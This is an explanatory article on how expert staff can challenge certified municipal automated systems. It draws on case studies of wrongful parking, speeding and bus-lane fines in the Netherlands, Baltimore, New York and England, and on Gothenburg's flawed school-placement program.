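# Human Oversight of Municipal AI: What Expert Staff Can Challenge When a Certified System Reports No Fault

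## What certification covers and what a "no fault" report means

Human oversight of municipal AI means having a person check, and where necessary overrule, the automated systems that cities use to issue fines, place pupils in schools, screen welfare claims and sort emergency calls. Expert staff usually do this. They are officials such as social workers, dispatchers and parking inspectors, who know the work but have no training in how the software works. Commonly, a person reviews the system's output before it takes effect, which is called having a human in the loop. Some systems use machine learning, and others follow rules that a programmer wrote. Many are called certified because they have formal approval, which may come from an independent body, a public authority or the system's own maker.

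Parking enforcement in the Netherlands is an example of this arrangement. At least forty Dutch municipalities use scan cars, which photograph parked vehicles, read the number plates with an image-recognition algorithm and look up each plate in a national register of parking rights. Gemeente Rotterdam promises drivers that a person always helps judge whether they owe a fine. Gemeente Den Haag (The Hague) says that photos of cars with no recorded payment go to an online Image Review System, where a member of the "scan team" judges each case and can send a colleague to the street if the photos leave doubt.

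Suppose that a reviewer on such a team keeps seeing fines for delivery vans on one shopping street. The reviewer used to patrol that street on foot and knows that drivers stop there to unload, which the rules allow, so the reviewer thinks the fines are wrong. A manager passes the complaint to the supplier, who replies that the system is certified and its logs are clean. Both statements could be true even if the fines are wrong.

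### Four claims in one reply

The supplier's answer is a no-fault report, a statement that the system is working as specified. Such a statement can come from the supplier, from the system's own logs or from a certificate. A listener may hear any of four claims in it:

1. The hardware and software run. The camera takes pictures and no program crashes.
2. The output follows the specification. A plate with no entry in the register produces a case for review.
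3. The specification fits the task. "No entry in the register" is a good enough test for "owes parking tax".
4. The results are accurate for this city's people now. Few of the drivers fined this month had paid or had an exemption.

Clean logs are evidence that the system runs, and a certificate based on proper tests is evidence that the output follows the specification. A no-fault report is normally evidence of nothing more. A log records the events that someone chose in advance to treat as errors, and a fine for a driver who was unloading is not one of them. Software testers also define "fault" and "failure" narrowly. In LIMSWiki's *Software verification and validation*, a fault is a wrong or missing function in the code, and a failure is that fault showing up when the program runs. By these definitions, code that correctly implements a bad rule can have neither.

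Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which checks that it is the right system for its intended use. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, phrases the two checks as "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" According to Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, AI does not change these questions but makes both harder to answer. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, says accuracy figures should always come with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. A plate reader's good score on a motorway is little evidence of how well it will work on a narrow street full of vans. One definition in a NIST glossary also requires evidence that the system fulfils its mission while in use, which no test before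 purchase can supply.

A supplier may have validation evidence, such as a trial in which inspectors checked a few hundred fines on the spot. This evidence would make its reply much stronger, and the city should ask to see it.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) that municipalities often mistake the accuracy of plate reading for the accuracy of the whole enforcement process. The two can differ greatly, as in Los Angeles, where police use plate readers that alert officers when a listed car drives past. The department's inspector general reviewed two months of alerts from 2025. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct plate matches and then found that the cars were not stolen. The specification itself can also be wrong. In Gothenburg,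 a school-placement program ran smoothly but measured distances in a straight line across a river.

### What the approver examined

Cities meet several kinds of approval, and they differ mostly in what somebody looked at before signing.

Independent type approval is the most demanding form of certification. A public authority tests a model of device against a standard, and the approval then covers every unit of that model. The Home Office does this for speed cameras in Britain. Highways England's *Variable speed limits* describes the aim as a measurement that the courts and the public readily accept, and a 1988 statute makes evidence from approved devices admissible by certificate. But a fine depends on the speed limit in force as well as the measured speed. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* (December 2025), the British minister Lightwood told Parliament that some cameras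 on national roads had been slightly out of sync with variable speed limit signs since a camera upgrade. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives an example. The sign changes from 40 to 50 miles per hour, the driver speeds up to 50, and the camera, still set to 40, flags the driver because it has measured the speed correctly but applied an outdated limit. National Highways, which runs the roads, counted about 2,650 such errors since 2021 among some 6 million activations of the affected cameras.

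A calibration certificate is narrower, recording only that one instrument gave readings within a stated tolerance of a reference on one date. This is good evidence about the instrument but no evidence about the software that uses its readings.

With a maker's declaration, the company that built the system states that it meets the requirements. The statement has some weight, since a false one can bring legal liability, but the company usually chose the tests as well. (Under EU law many high-risk AI systems will pass their conformity assessment this way, with the maker as assessor.)

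The city's own internal review often covers privacy rather than whether the fines are correct. The Municipality of Apeldoorn's *Scan car* (2026), an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, lists a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of processing personal data. The municipal executive of Gemeente Harlingen (2025) adopted a privacy protocol for a one-year scan-car pilot. A city can handle personal data properly and still fine the wrong people. Reviews of the fining itself seem to be rare. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens surveyed municipalities in January 2025, only one reported having carried out both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars.

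Finally, a council or a public board may vote for a system. In November 2026 San Francisco's transport agency approved a $55 million system of AI bus cameras to detect drivers who block bus lanes and stops. *SFMTA Approves $55 Million AI Camera System* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the agency expects it to help process up to five times as many citations as now. Such a vote establishes that a public body wants the system and will pay for it. It does not test the system, though the members may have read test results beforehand.

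Each of these approvals has a date, and software changes after it. In September 2026, police in Colorado Springs said they had found more than 2,000 incorrect speeding citations. A software update had led to double charges, according to Blyn (2026) in *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update*. An official who is told that a system is certified therefore does well to ask for the document and check who examined the system, what they examined, and which version it was.

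### What staff know and what they cannot see

The reviewer's doubt about the vans comes from knowing the place, the rule and often the person. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that an inspector on foot can walk round a car and notice a damaged plate or a driver carrying boxes. The scan car takes still pictures as it passes. The problem is worse for disabled drivers, whose parking permit is a paper card behind the windscreen. The card belongs to a person and has no automatic link to a number plate, so a lookup by plate will not find it, and the photo may not show it.

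An official who reviews cases at a desk instead of on the street loses much of this knowledge. Of nine Dutch municipalities in the same survey, four judged every case on screen, three sent someone out when the reviewer was in doubt, and two always checked on the street. Employers set no time limit for the desk work, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that reviewers get through dozens of images a minute. That pace leaves them open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

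Staff normally cannot see the code, the data that trained the image recognition, or the error logs, all of which the supplier holds. To them, a fine caused by a late payment record looks the same as a fine caused by no payment. Some checks can help without access to the code. One supplier shows reviewers the make and colour registered to the plate, so they can spot a likely misread when the photo shows a red van but the records list a grey hatchback. Parking contractors can also check the register again at night, in case it was down when the car drove past.

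Expert knowledge is therefore useful mainly for judging whether the specification fits the task and whether the results are accurate in the municipality, which the no-fault report doesn't cover. NIST gives subject-matter experts a similar role in helping to interpret test results and fit the tests to the conditions of use. However, a reviewer who remembers six wrong fines has good evidence that the rule sometimes gives wrong results, but almost none about how often.

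### Errors that reach the desk and errors that do not

Finding out how often means counting two kinds of error. A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, here a driver who had paid. A false negative is a case wrongly passed over, a driver who had not paid and whom the system let through. Take an invented day with 10,000 parked cars:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not paid | 150 | 50 | 200 |
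| Had paid | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 170 | 9,830 | 10,000 |

The system is right about 9,930 cars out of 10,000, so the supplier can truthfully advertise 99.3 percent accuracy. The false positive rate, the share of paying drivers whom the system flags, is 20 in 9,800, or 0.2 percent. But the false discovery rate, the share of flagged drivers who had paid, is 20 in 170, or nearly 12 percent, and this is the figure that matters to someone who has been fined. It is much higher than the false positive rate because paying drivers vastly outnumber the others, so wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them adds many people to the small flagged group.

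The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens makes the same point at national scale. With a false positive rate of 0.2 percent and 370 million scans a year, about 750,000 fines would be wrong, some 15 percent of the total. That calculation is illustrative and includes a guess about drivers who never object. The survey suggests that drivers get about a tenth of all scan-car fines annulled by objecting. Since not everyone with a wrong fine objects, the authority puts the true share of wrong fines above 10 percent.

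Even careful reviewers cannot tell how many non-payers the system missed, because they see only the cases it flagged. In the example, they would see the same 170 cases, including the same 20 mistakes, whether the system had missed 5 non-payers that day or 500. In the Dutch system, the software also deletes the photos as soon as the register shows a valid parking right. This protects privacy, but if the camera misread a plate as that of a car that had paid, nobody can discover the error later. To count the misses, a city has to send inspectors to check a random sample of the cars that the system passed.

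The Roseville Police Department in California uses plate readers to look for stolen cars and vehicles linked to felonies, and it reports that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts were misreads. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photo with the listed plate, and an officer must then confirm the physical plate by eye. Staff can catch these errors because they have something to check besides the machine's output. The department gives no figure for wanted cars that drove past without an alert, and the staff who answer alerts could not supply one.

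### Overriding one case and halting the system

If the reviewer declines to fine a van driver, that is an override, meaning a staff decision that departs from the system's output in a single case. The system will still flag the next van on the same street. One Dutch driver received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp in a short time after the municipality failed to properly record a new number plate the driver had reported. Cancelling any one of those fines would not have corrected the record that caused them.

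Even a formal right to override a system may not work in practice. Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the formal right to change the result. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to depart from the output, and intentions that fit the role. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, likewise asks for override rights that are "operationally meaningful, not only formally available".

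Authority to halt is the power to suspend a system for all cases, and the person at the screen rarely has it. Five of the nine Dutch municipalities had a partial substitute, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls a circuit breaker. This is an automatic limit or alert when the same car receives several fines, such as a maximum of one fine a day or an investigation after three in two weeks. It protects the driver from accumulating fines, but the scan cars keep operating. Stopping them is up to the municipality as deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and often its contractor as well. Six of the nine had outsourced enforcement, collection, objections and IT together, though each fine legally remained the municipality's own decision.

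The British speed camera case shows both powers in use. A challenge to a single speeding offence exposed the problem on one motorway, and National Highways told the transport department about it on 10 September 2025. By 13 October, National Highways had established that the fault was national. Lightwood told Parliament that its executives instructed the camera supplier on 17 October to pause all transfers of variable-speed data to the police. This was 37 days after National Highways first told the department.

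## Traffic cameras: approved devices, signed tickets and wrong fines

The English motorway cameras measured speed correctly but compared it with an out-of-date limit. In Baltimore in 2012, many of the speeds recorded by the cameras were wrong. A police officer had looked at the photographs on each ticket and signed it, but a driver who studied the same photographs could sometimes tell that the speed was wrong.

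Baltimore's speed cameras used radar and had no machine learning. A contractor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, owned and operated all 83, according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014). ABA Journal's *Lawyer Plans Court Challenge to $40 Speeding Ticket* reports that the cameras brought the city $48 million in their first three years.

### How Baltimore made a ticket

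A traffic radar sends out a radio wave and measures how much the echo's frequency differs from the original. The difference is 2vf/c, where v is the speed of the reflecting surface along the beam, f is the transmitted frequency and c is the speed of light. At 24 gigahertz, a common frequency for such devices, a car moving at 38 miles per hour shifts the echo by about 2,700 hertz, which the unit converts into a speed. If the speed was at least 12 miles per hour over the limit, the photographs went to review, with a police officer as the last reviewer. Once the officer had signed, the car's owner got a bill for $40.

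Maryland law required the operator to run the manufacturer's self-test and sign a daily log of it, and an independent laboratory to check the device's calibration once a year. A radar self-test typically feeds the electronics a signal of known frequency and checks that the unit reports the right speed. Both checks are good evidence that the unit converts echoes into speeds correctly, but neither can establish which object in the street produced a particular echo. George Nilson, the city solicitor, whose office did not run the programme, told the ABA Journal that large vehicles driving past can distort a speed camera's measurements. This can happen even when the radar is perfectly calibrated.

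The officer's signature was meant to fill this gap. Under the same law, every ticket carried a signed statement that the recorded images showed the vehicle speeding. The officer had the images of that vehicle on screen.

In April 2012 Daniel Doty, a lawyer, got a ticket for driving at 38 miles per hour in a 25 zone on East Cold Spring Lane. WTOP's *Baltimore speed cam cites a stopped car* (2012) describes both photographs as showing his car at a red light with its brake lights on while traffic passed on the cross street. A three-second video showed the same thing. "It was like someone was so obviously asleep at the switch," Doty said in Raw Story's *Baltimore man gets speed camera ticket for going 0 mph* (2012). A police spokesman blamed a "perfect storm of errors". The city dismissed the ticket at Doty's court hearing in December, where Doty said the court declined to watch the video. This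 was the seventh Baltimore camera that the *Baltimore Sun*'s reporters had found producing false speeds.

### Two photographs and a distance

A reviewer can estimate a car's speed without relying on the radar if two time-stamped photographs show the same fixed object, such as a lamp post or a lane marking. The reviewer uses the object to estimate how far the car moved between the photographs, then divides that distance by the time between them. At 38 miles per hour, a car travels 17 metres per second, so it moves 8.5 metres in half a second.

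| Speed (mph) | Metres per second | Distance in half a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 m |
| 25 (the limit) | 11.2 | 5.6 m |
| 37 (lowest speed for a ticket) | 16.5 | 8.3 m |
| 38 (Doty's ticket) | 17.0 | 8.5 m |

A typical car is about four and a half metres long, so its length can be used to estimate how far it travelled between photographs. At the ticketed speed, Doty's car should have moved nearly two car lengths in the half second between photographs, but it had not moved at all.

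The check is rough, because a reviewer who misjudges the distance by one metre over half a second gets the speed wrong by two metres per second, or about 4.5 miles per hour. Nobody should throw out a ticket for 37 mph because the photographs suggest 34. But in that half second, a car just fast enough for a ticket travels 2.7 metres farther than a car at the limit, which is more than half a car length and visible without instruments. *Behind the Story*, IRE's account for other reporters of the *Sun*'s investigation, attributes the discovery of the errors to "simple math".

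The same arithmetic would not have revealed a different Baltimore error. Xerox had entered the speed limit for a camera on Cold Spring Lane as 30 miles per hour instead of 25, according to The Recycler's *Xerox traffic cameras issue incorrect speeding tickets* (2013), and about 6,000 tickets had to be voided. Two photographs can confirm a car's speed, but they don't show the limit unless a sign is in the frame. An officer who knew the street could have noticed the wrong limit.

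The reviewers had not noticed that a Mazda was standing at a red light. Mark Talbot, a senior executive at Xerox, explained to ITS International that the company had done a poor job of retraining some of the officials who processed citations. He said someone should have noticed the anomalies in the images, including incorrect speeds, as part of the review process. Xerox was counting on human reviewers to catch the radar's mistakes, but the reviewers seem to have relied on the radar. When a file arrives with the speed already filled in, a reviewer may check only the other details, such as whether the plate is legible and the car matches it.

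The number of tickets probably mattered too. The city issued roughly 700,000 in fiscal year 2012, or about 1,900 a day. Spending just one minute on each would take 32 hours of officers' time a day, not counting any cases they rejected. Even a conscientious officer could sign many bad tickets when the speed was already printed, the review was short and nobody had told them to do the calculation. CityLab put much of the blame on the contractor's incentives and called the affair a lesson in bad government contracting.

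### The audit the city kept to itself

Estimates of the ticket error rate varied widely. The city put it at 0.25 percent. Xerox admitted problems with less than 0.5 percent of citations, and had found five faulty cameras and shut them down. In February 2013 the city hired an engineering consultant, URS, to review the previous year, and URS found an error rate of more than 10 percent, more than 40 times the city's figure.

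URS's auditors used Xerox's citation database to take the first tickets that each camera location had produced after 15 May 2012, 933 in all. They compared the radar speed on each ticket with the distance the car had travelled between its two photographs. They judged 10.6 percent of the tickets wrong and roughly another quarter questionable. Of the 37 cameras in the sample, 25 had issued at least one wrong ticket. Error rates varied widely between cameras, and WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials* gives rates of 45 percent for one and 58 percent for another.

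Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams* (2014) applies a 10 percent error rate to the year's 700,000 tickets and gets 70,000 wrong ones, worth $2.8 million. This is only a fair first guess, because URS sampled about the same number of tickets from every camera, busy or quiet, so its figure is closer to an average over cameras than to a share of all tickets. The true total would be higher if the worst cameras were also the busiest, and lower if they were quiet. But no plausible reweighting brings 10 percent down to a quarter of one percent. The most likely reason for the gap is that the low figures came from errors that had already come to light, and most drivers pay a $40 ticket rather than contest it.

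The city had the findings in April 2013 but did not publish them, even when members of the City Council asked. Broadwater and Calvert (2014) reported them in the *Sun* on 22 January 2014, in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*. The next day, in the Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), a spokesman called the document inconclusive, noted that its own text included the same reservation, and denied any attempt to keep the findings from the public. To its credit, the city had taken the cameras offline, voided erroneous tickets and paid refunds. But a driver who had paid without looking at the photographs had little reason to check them while the official error rate was one in 400.

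By then the programme was over. Xerox's contract had ended in 2012, and the city had tried other contractors before abandoning the cameras. Individual officers could always have overridden the system by refusing to sign a ticket. Only the contractor and the city had the authority to order a halt, and they used it after a newspaper's checks.

Baltimore later brought speed cameras back. The Baltimore City Comptroller audited the new programme for the ten months to April 2018 and gave erroneous violations their own section of the report. *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*, from a site hostile to traffic cameras, calculates an error rate of at least 2.9 percent from the city's figures. Even this critic's figure was well below the rate URS had found.

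### New York's bus-lane cameras

New York's wrong tickets of 2024 did involve AI. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), a state agency, runs the city's buses and uses cameras behind their windshields to detect vehicles that block bus lanes. Hayden AI supplies the cameras under an $83 million contract. When the software detects a violation, it packages video, still images, the plate, the location and a time stamp. The MTA sends this evidence to the city's Department of Transportation, where a person is supposed to review every case before the city issues a ticket.

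George Han received three tickets in one day for blocking the bus lane on East 79th Street. He knew the parking rules there and that the spots were legal. He had about ten tickets by the time NBC New York reported the story. Fines for repeat offences rise from $50 to $250 within a year, according to New York City's report on the cameras, so ten upheld violations would have cost $2,000. The MTA eventually reversed about 3,800 tickets from two bus routes. More than 870 of them had gone to legally parked vehicles, according to Rutgers' *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions*.

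Most of the others appear to have had a different fault. On new routes, drivers normally get warnings instead of fines for the first 60 days. In WBHM's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers who block bus*, an MTA spokesman called this the "shakeout phase" for finding and fixing glitches, and said that the system had issued tickets during what was meant to be a warning period. That period was the closest thing the cameras had to an acceptance test on a new street. State law had authorised the cameras and the MTA had signed a contract for them, but neither step could show whether someone had entered the right kerb rules for East 79th Street.

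Hayden's spokesman said the problems had "nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and came from configuration. This is the kind of no-fault report a parking reviewer might get from a supplier, and it may well be accurate. The image recognition could have found the car, read the plate and placed it on the map correctly every time. The driver still got a fine for parking legally, because the city's rules are entered through the configuration.

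The department declined to explain how its reviewers had missed hundreds of these cases. Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras* reports that it also declined to say how many reviewers it has. All its traffic cameras together produce more than 40,000 violations a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working a full shift on nothing else. The task was also harder than Baltimore's in one respect. A video of a parked car can show where it stood but not whether parking was legal at that spot and hour, so the reviewer needed to know the street or look up the rule. The video also couldn't show that the route was still in its warning period.

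In a similar case across the bay from San Francisco, the Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District sent $110 tickets to owners of cars parked legally, away from any bus stop. It too said that staff reviewed the cases. San Francisco's newly approved AI bus cameras will put reviewers in the same position, probably with far more citations to judge. Duplicate charges like those in Colorado Springs can also be hard to catch when staff review cases one at a time, because each citation can look correct on its own.

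### The approved cameras on English motorways

Unlike the cameras in Baltimore and New York, the HADECS3X cameras on England's motorways had national type approval, granted by the Home Office. Avon and Somerset Police's *Speed camera certificates* includes a set for the cameras on the M4 and M5, which suggests that their calibration was in order. The fault was discovered after a driver on the M5 challenged a fine. That driver could have found nothing wrong with the camera's certificate and still been right about the fine.

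The wrong fines came from a delay between the variable speed signs and the cameras. When a limit changed, the camera went on applying the old one for about 10 seconds, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. AutoSpies' *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (2026) gives a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 270 metres in 10 seconds and 460 metres in 17.33 seconds. If the limit had just fallen, the delay could also let a speeding driver escape a fine, and the official count of erroneous activations leaves out those cases.

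A test of the camera's speed measurement could not find this error, because the speed was right. The check with two photographs could not find it either. The government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, explains that the police decide on each prosecution after examining the evidence. National Highways only supplies the equipment. But to notice the error, an officer would have needed to compare the exact second the sign changed with the exact second of the photograph. Highways Magazine reports that the remedy the Home Office approved in December 2025 was a data check before prosecution.

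The fault dated from a 2019 upgrade, and the known errors occurred between 2021 and 2025. National Highways could have ended them sooner. The government commissioned a review from Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the transport department, so the review was independent of National Highways but less clearly independent of the department. Ames (2026) quotes from it in a critical blog post, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*. National Highways first learned of an issue in January 2025, eight months before it told the department. Westall identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem, and listed "incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale" and "voices not heard" among the causes.

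Once the police knew about the fault, they went further than National Highways had. Lightwood told Parliament that the National Police Chiefs' Council had instructed all affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected those cases. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled as a result. Most of them had presumably been speeding, but nobody could quickly separate the wrong cases from the correct ones.

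In November 2026 the Home Office withdrew the type approval altogether, after further testing had turned up a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. Without approval the cameras are in effect useless for catching speeding drivers, as Jervis (2026), in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*, reported, and National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, for their use in enforcement. So type approval did work as a brake in the end, seven years after the upgrade. Until then it had worked the other way, as a reason to trust the evidence. (English courts add a general presumption that computers work properly, which did far greater harm in the Post Office case.)

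In a similar case that month, South Australia's police withdrew 8,000 fines worth $4.7 million over a "non-compliance issue" in their mobile speed cameras, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026).

### The case for the cameras

Despite these problems, cameras can still be useful. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* found that the average fixed speed camera site produced 123 notices a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022. It also found the city's oversight of its vendor generally adequate. Drivers probably slowed down, though part of the fall could come from the city adding cameras on quieter streets, and fewer notices does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. The MTA (2024) says that bus camera enforcement speeds up buses and reduces collisions. The MTA runs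 the programme, so it is not neutral, but it is believable that buses benefit from not having to swerve round parked vans.

British ministers knew in October 2025 that the motorway fault was national but did not announce it until December. Lightwood explained that they had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement, and so perhaps change how people drove, before a solution was ready. This reasoning has some merit, since variable limits depend on drivers believing in them. But for two months, wrongly convicted drivers had no way to learn about evidence in their favour.

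The error rates are also mostly low. The 2,650 English errors were about 0.04 percent of activations on the affected cameras. New York's 3,800 wrong tickets were less than 1 percent of the 438,660 bus-camera notices the city issued between 2019 and August 2024, although the periods do not match exactly. Police officers with radar guns make mistakes too, and a city that switches off its cameras must accept more speeding or pay for more officers.

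The error rate across all tickets is the right number for deciding whether to keep a programme, but it is a poor guide to any particular ticket because errors cluster. New York's errors came from two bus routes, and England's came from the seconds after a sign changed. A Baltimore officer who used the official rate to judge a ticket from the city's worst camera would have put the chance of a mistake at one in 400, when it was more than one in two.

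## Gothenburg's school placements: a parent has to prove the code wrong

In 2020, a new program in Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, sent many children to schools across the river. Parents had little information for checking whether a placement was right, because that depended on thousands of other placements and each family could see only its own.

Until then, administrators had allocated school places with spreadsheets. The program took over that work for about 12,000 of the 48,000 pupils in the city's schools. It followed rules that programmers had written, with no machine learning, and it seems to have had no approval beyond the city's own decision to use it. The fullest account is Charlotta Kronblad's chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025). Kronblad is a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. She is also the mother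 of one of the pupils, and she sued the city, but the city's statements confirm parts of her account.

### Walking distance and the river

Under Sweden's Education Act, a municipality must place a pupil at the school the parents choose, unless this would override another pupil's legitimate claim to a school near home. Each municipality decides what "near" means. In Gothenburg, the limit was about two kilometres up to Year 3, four in Years 4 to 6 and eight in Years 7 to 9, measured along the route a child would walk or cycle, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020). Living closest to a school does not by itself give a pupil priority, because a pupil who lives slightly farther away may have no other school within reach. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court settled that point in a case from Lund, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *HFD 2015 ref. 50* (2015).

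Gothenburg's program measured distance in a straight line. About a hundred children from Majorna, on the south bank of the river, got places at Lindholmen, on the north bank. The two districts are close on a map, but a child travelling between them had to take a tram, a bus and a boat.

In a 2025 article for the Brussels think tank FEPS, Kronblad writes that the program optimised only for straight-line distance and left out parents' wishes. The city's auditors later made the milder finding that it had not taken enough account of those wishes. By the city's preliminary figures, 78 percent of pupils got their first choice, down from 88 percent the year before. This is consistent with either account, since most parents want a nearby school anyway. The share of pupils who got none of their listed schools rose from 4 to 13 percent, even though parents could now list five schools instead of three.

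### Two pupils and two schools

An invented example shows how the error spread. Alva and Bo are both starting Year 4, so the limit is four kilometres. Alva lives on the south bank and wants South School. Bo lives on the north bank and wants North School. Each school has one place left.

| | Straight line | Walking route |
|---|---|---|
| Alva to South School | 1.9 km | 2.0 km |
| Alva to North School | 0.5 km | 4.3 km |
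| Bo to North School | 1.5 km | 1.6 km |
| Bo to South School | 2.0 km | 2.3 km |

Suppose the program picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. (The real one had many more schools and rules.) By walking distance, giving both children the school they want totals 3.6 kilometres and swapping them totals 6.6, so both get their choice. By straight-line distance, the totals are 3.4 and 2.5 kilometres, so the program swaps them, and Alva has to walk 4.3 kilometres to a school within sight across the water.

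Only one of the four distances, Alva's, is badly wrong, but Bo has lost his place too. His parents could check every figure about him and find no problem, because South School is 2.3 kilometres away, well within the limit. An official who reviewed Bo's case on its own would approve it. With 12,000 pupils, a third child may have needed Bo's new place at South School, and so on. Kronblad points out that a family's placement might depend on a faulty decision five steps away.

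### What the school administration could explain

The city posted the placements on its website at four in the afternoon on 30 April 2020. Parents telephoned each other and found a pattern that they could not have seen from any single placement. Kronblad's son's class had ended up in eight schools, and four children from the same block had places at four of those schools.

In The Guardian's *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (2026), Kronblad recalls that when parents called the school administration, nobody seemed able or willing to explain the placements, and staff calmly told them they could appeal. Staff may well have been unable to explain them. The administration had made only a few spot checks before publishing the placements. Its rules required staff to pass any decision against the parents' wishes to a supervisor, but they had not done so, and the person who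 had formally made those decisions had never seen them.

Headteachers warned the administration about the problem beforehand, and so did the software's developers, who said that straight-line distances would give anomalous results. The administration went ahead anyway. This differs from the usual dispute over a no-fault report, in which local staff have doubts but the supplier insists that the system works.

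The administration did not review the results because it feared that staff might be tempted to alter individual placements. This fear had some basis. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) summarises an outside review from December 2020, which found that parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on case officers, although none of the pupils in its spot checks had gained a place that way. But the administration could have let staff read the results and report patterns without letting them change any single child's school. Anyone who knew Gothenburg and had a map could have noticed a hundred Majorna children crossing the river. A known-answer test, in which staff ran the system on a made-up pupil living across the river from a school, would also have exposed the fault. Staff needed a way to hold back the whole batch,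 and the administration could have given them one without letting them override individual placements.

### Corrections for some, appeals for the rest

Within three weeks, on 19 May, the city began correcting the worst cases by sending new offers to about 70 pupils entering Year 4 whose schools were both unwanted and too far away. It included families who had not appealed, which was fairer than helping only those who complained. Families could take the new place or keep the old one, and no other pupil would lose a place. The acting head of the unit, Nils Kaiser, apologised and said the city should have made sure every pupil got a school near home. According to Kronblad, the administration admitted in early summer that it had ignored its own eight-kilometre rule and offered to put things right for 450 children.

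In the invented example, Alva would get such an offer because her walk is over the limit, but Bo would not. The city counted a placement as a mistake only if the school was too far away, so it left out children whom the error had moved to another school within the limit.

Parents could appeal or ask for a transfer. By 20 May, they had filed about 875 appeals and 2,500 transfer requests. The outside reviewers found that staff had no case-management system for this work and that their instructions changed partway through, so similar cases were treated differently. The reviewers also saw a risk that staff had changed decisions without proper grounds. But even a perfectly run appeals process would have treated the other placements as fixed, and much of the error was in those placements.

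### Kronblad's lawsuit

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. She asked the Administrative Court in Gothenburg to find the code itself unlawful, rather than to give her son a different school. She believed such a ruling would invalidate the whole process and force the city to allocate every place again. Swedish law lets residents challenge a municipal decision through legality review, in which the court can annul the decision but cannot replace it.

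She claimed that the municipality had fully automated the decisions, which the law did not permit municipalities to do until July 2022. She also claimed that the program used straight-line distance and disregarded what parents wanted, and that the errors had spread across the city because the placements depended on each other.

To prove this, she asked the city for the code in about 20 emails. The city neither sent it nor formally refused, which made things worse for her, because in Sweden a person can appeal a refusal to release a public document. So she gave the court statistics on the actual placements and used them to argue what the program must have been doing.

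The city replied that the decisions had not been automated, that the program was only a support tool for officials, and that it had done its best to respect parents' wishes. It offered no evidence for any of this. The court held that Kronblad had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and prove that software, not municipal officials, had made the decisions. It found her analysis of the results insufficient and ruled against her without asking to see the code.

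Her evidence was probably better at showing how the code measured distance than whether officials had approved the placements. If pupils are repeatedly placed at schools that are close in a straight line but far on foot, straight-line measurement is by far the most likely explanation. But a list of placements doesn't show whether an official approved each one, and in the passage of the judgment that Kronblad quotes, the court wanted her to prove this point. The city could easily have answered the question by showing who had reviewed the decisions and when, but, as the auditors later found, an honest answer would have hurt its case.

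The court could have shifted the burden of proof to the municipality. In a June 2024 judgment, the same court explained that the complainant normally has to show that a municipal decision is unlawful, but that the burden can pass to the municipality, which must be able to account for the basis of its decision (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, 2024). It cited a Supreme Administrative Court ruling from 2010, ten years before Kronblad sued. The normal rule is sensible because otherwise a bare allegation would be enough to make a municipality defend any decision, but Kronblad had brought much more than an allegation.

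The parent in the 2024 case won. She wanted her daughter at the same school as an older brother, but the city had given places there to four pupils because they were guaranteed a place near home. The city's written rules put siblings first, so the court annulled the decision. The dispute did not depend on code, because the city had stated its reason and the judges could compare it with the rules. The Lund parents had a similar advantage in 2015, because their municipality said that it had in principle filled the school with the pupils who lived closest. Kronblad, by contrast, had to establish what the city had done before she could argue that it was illegal.

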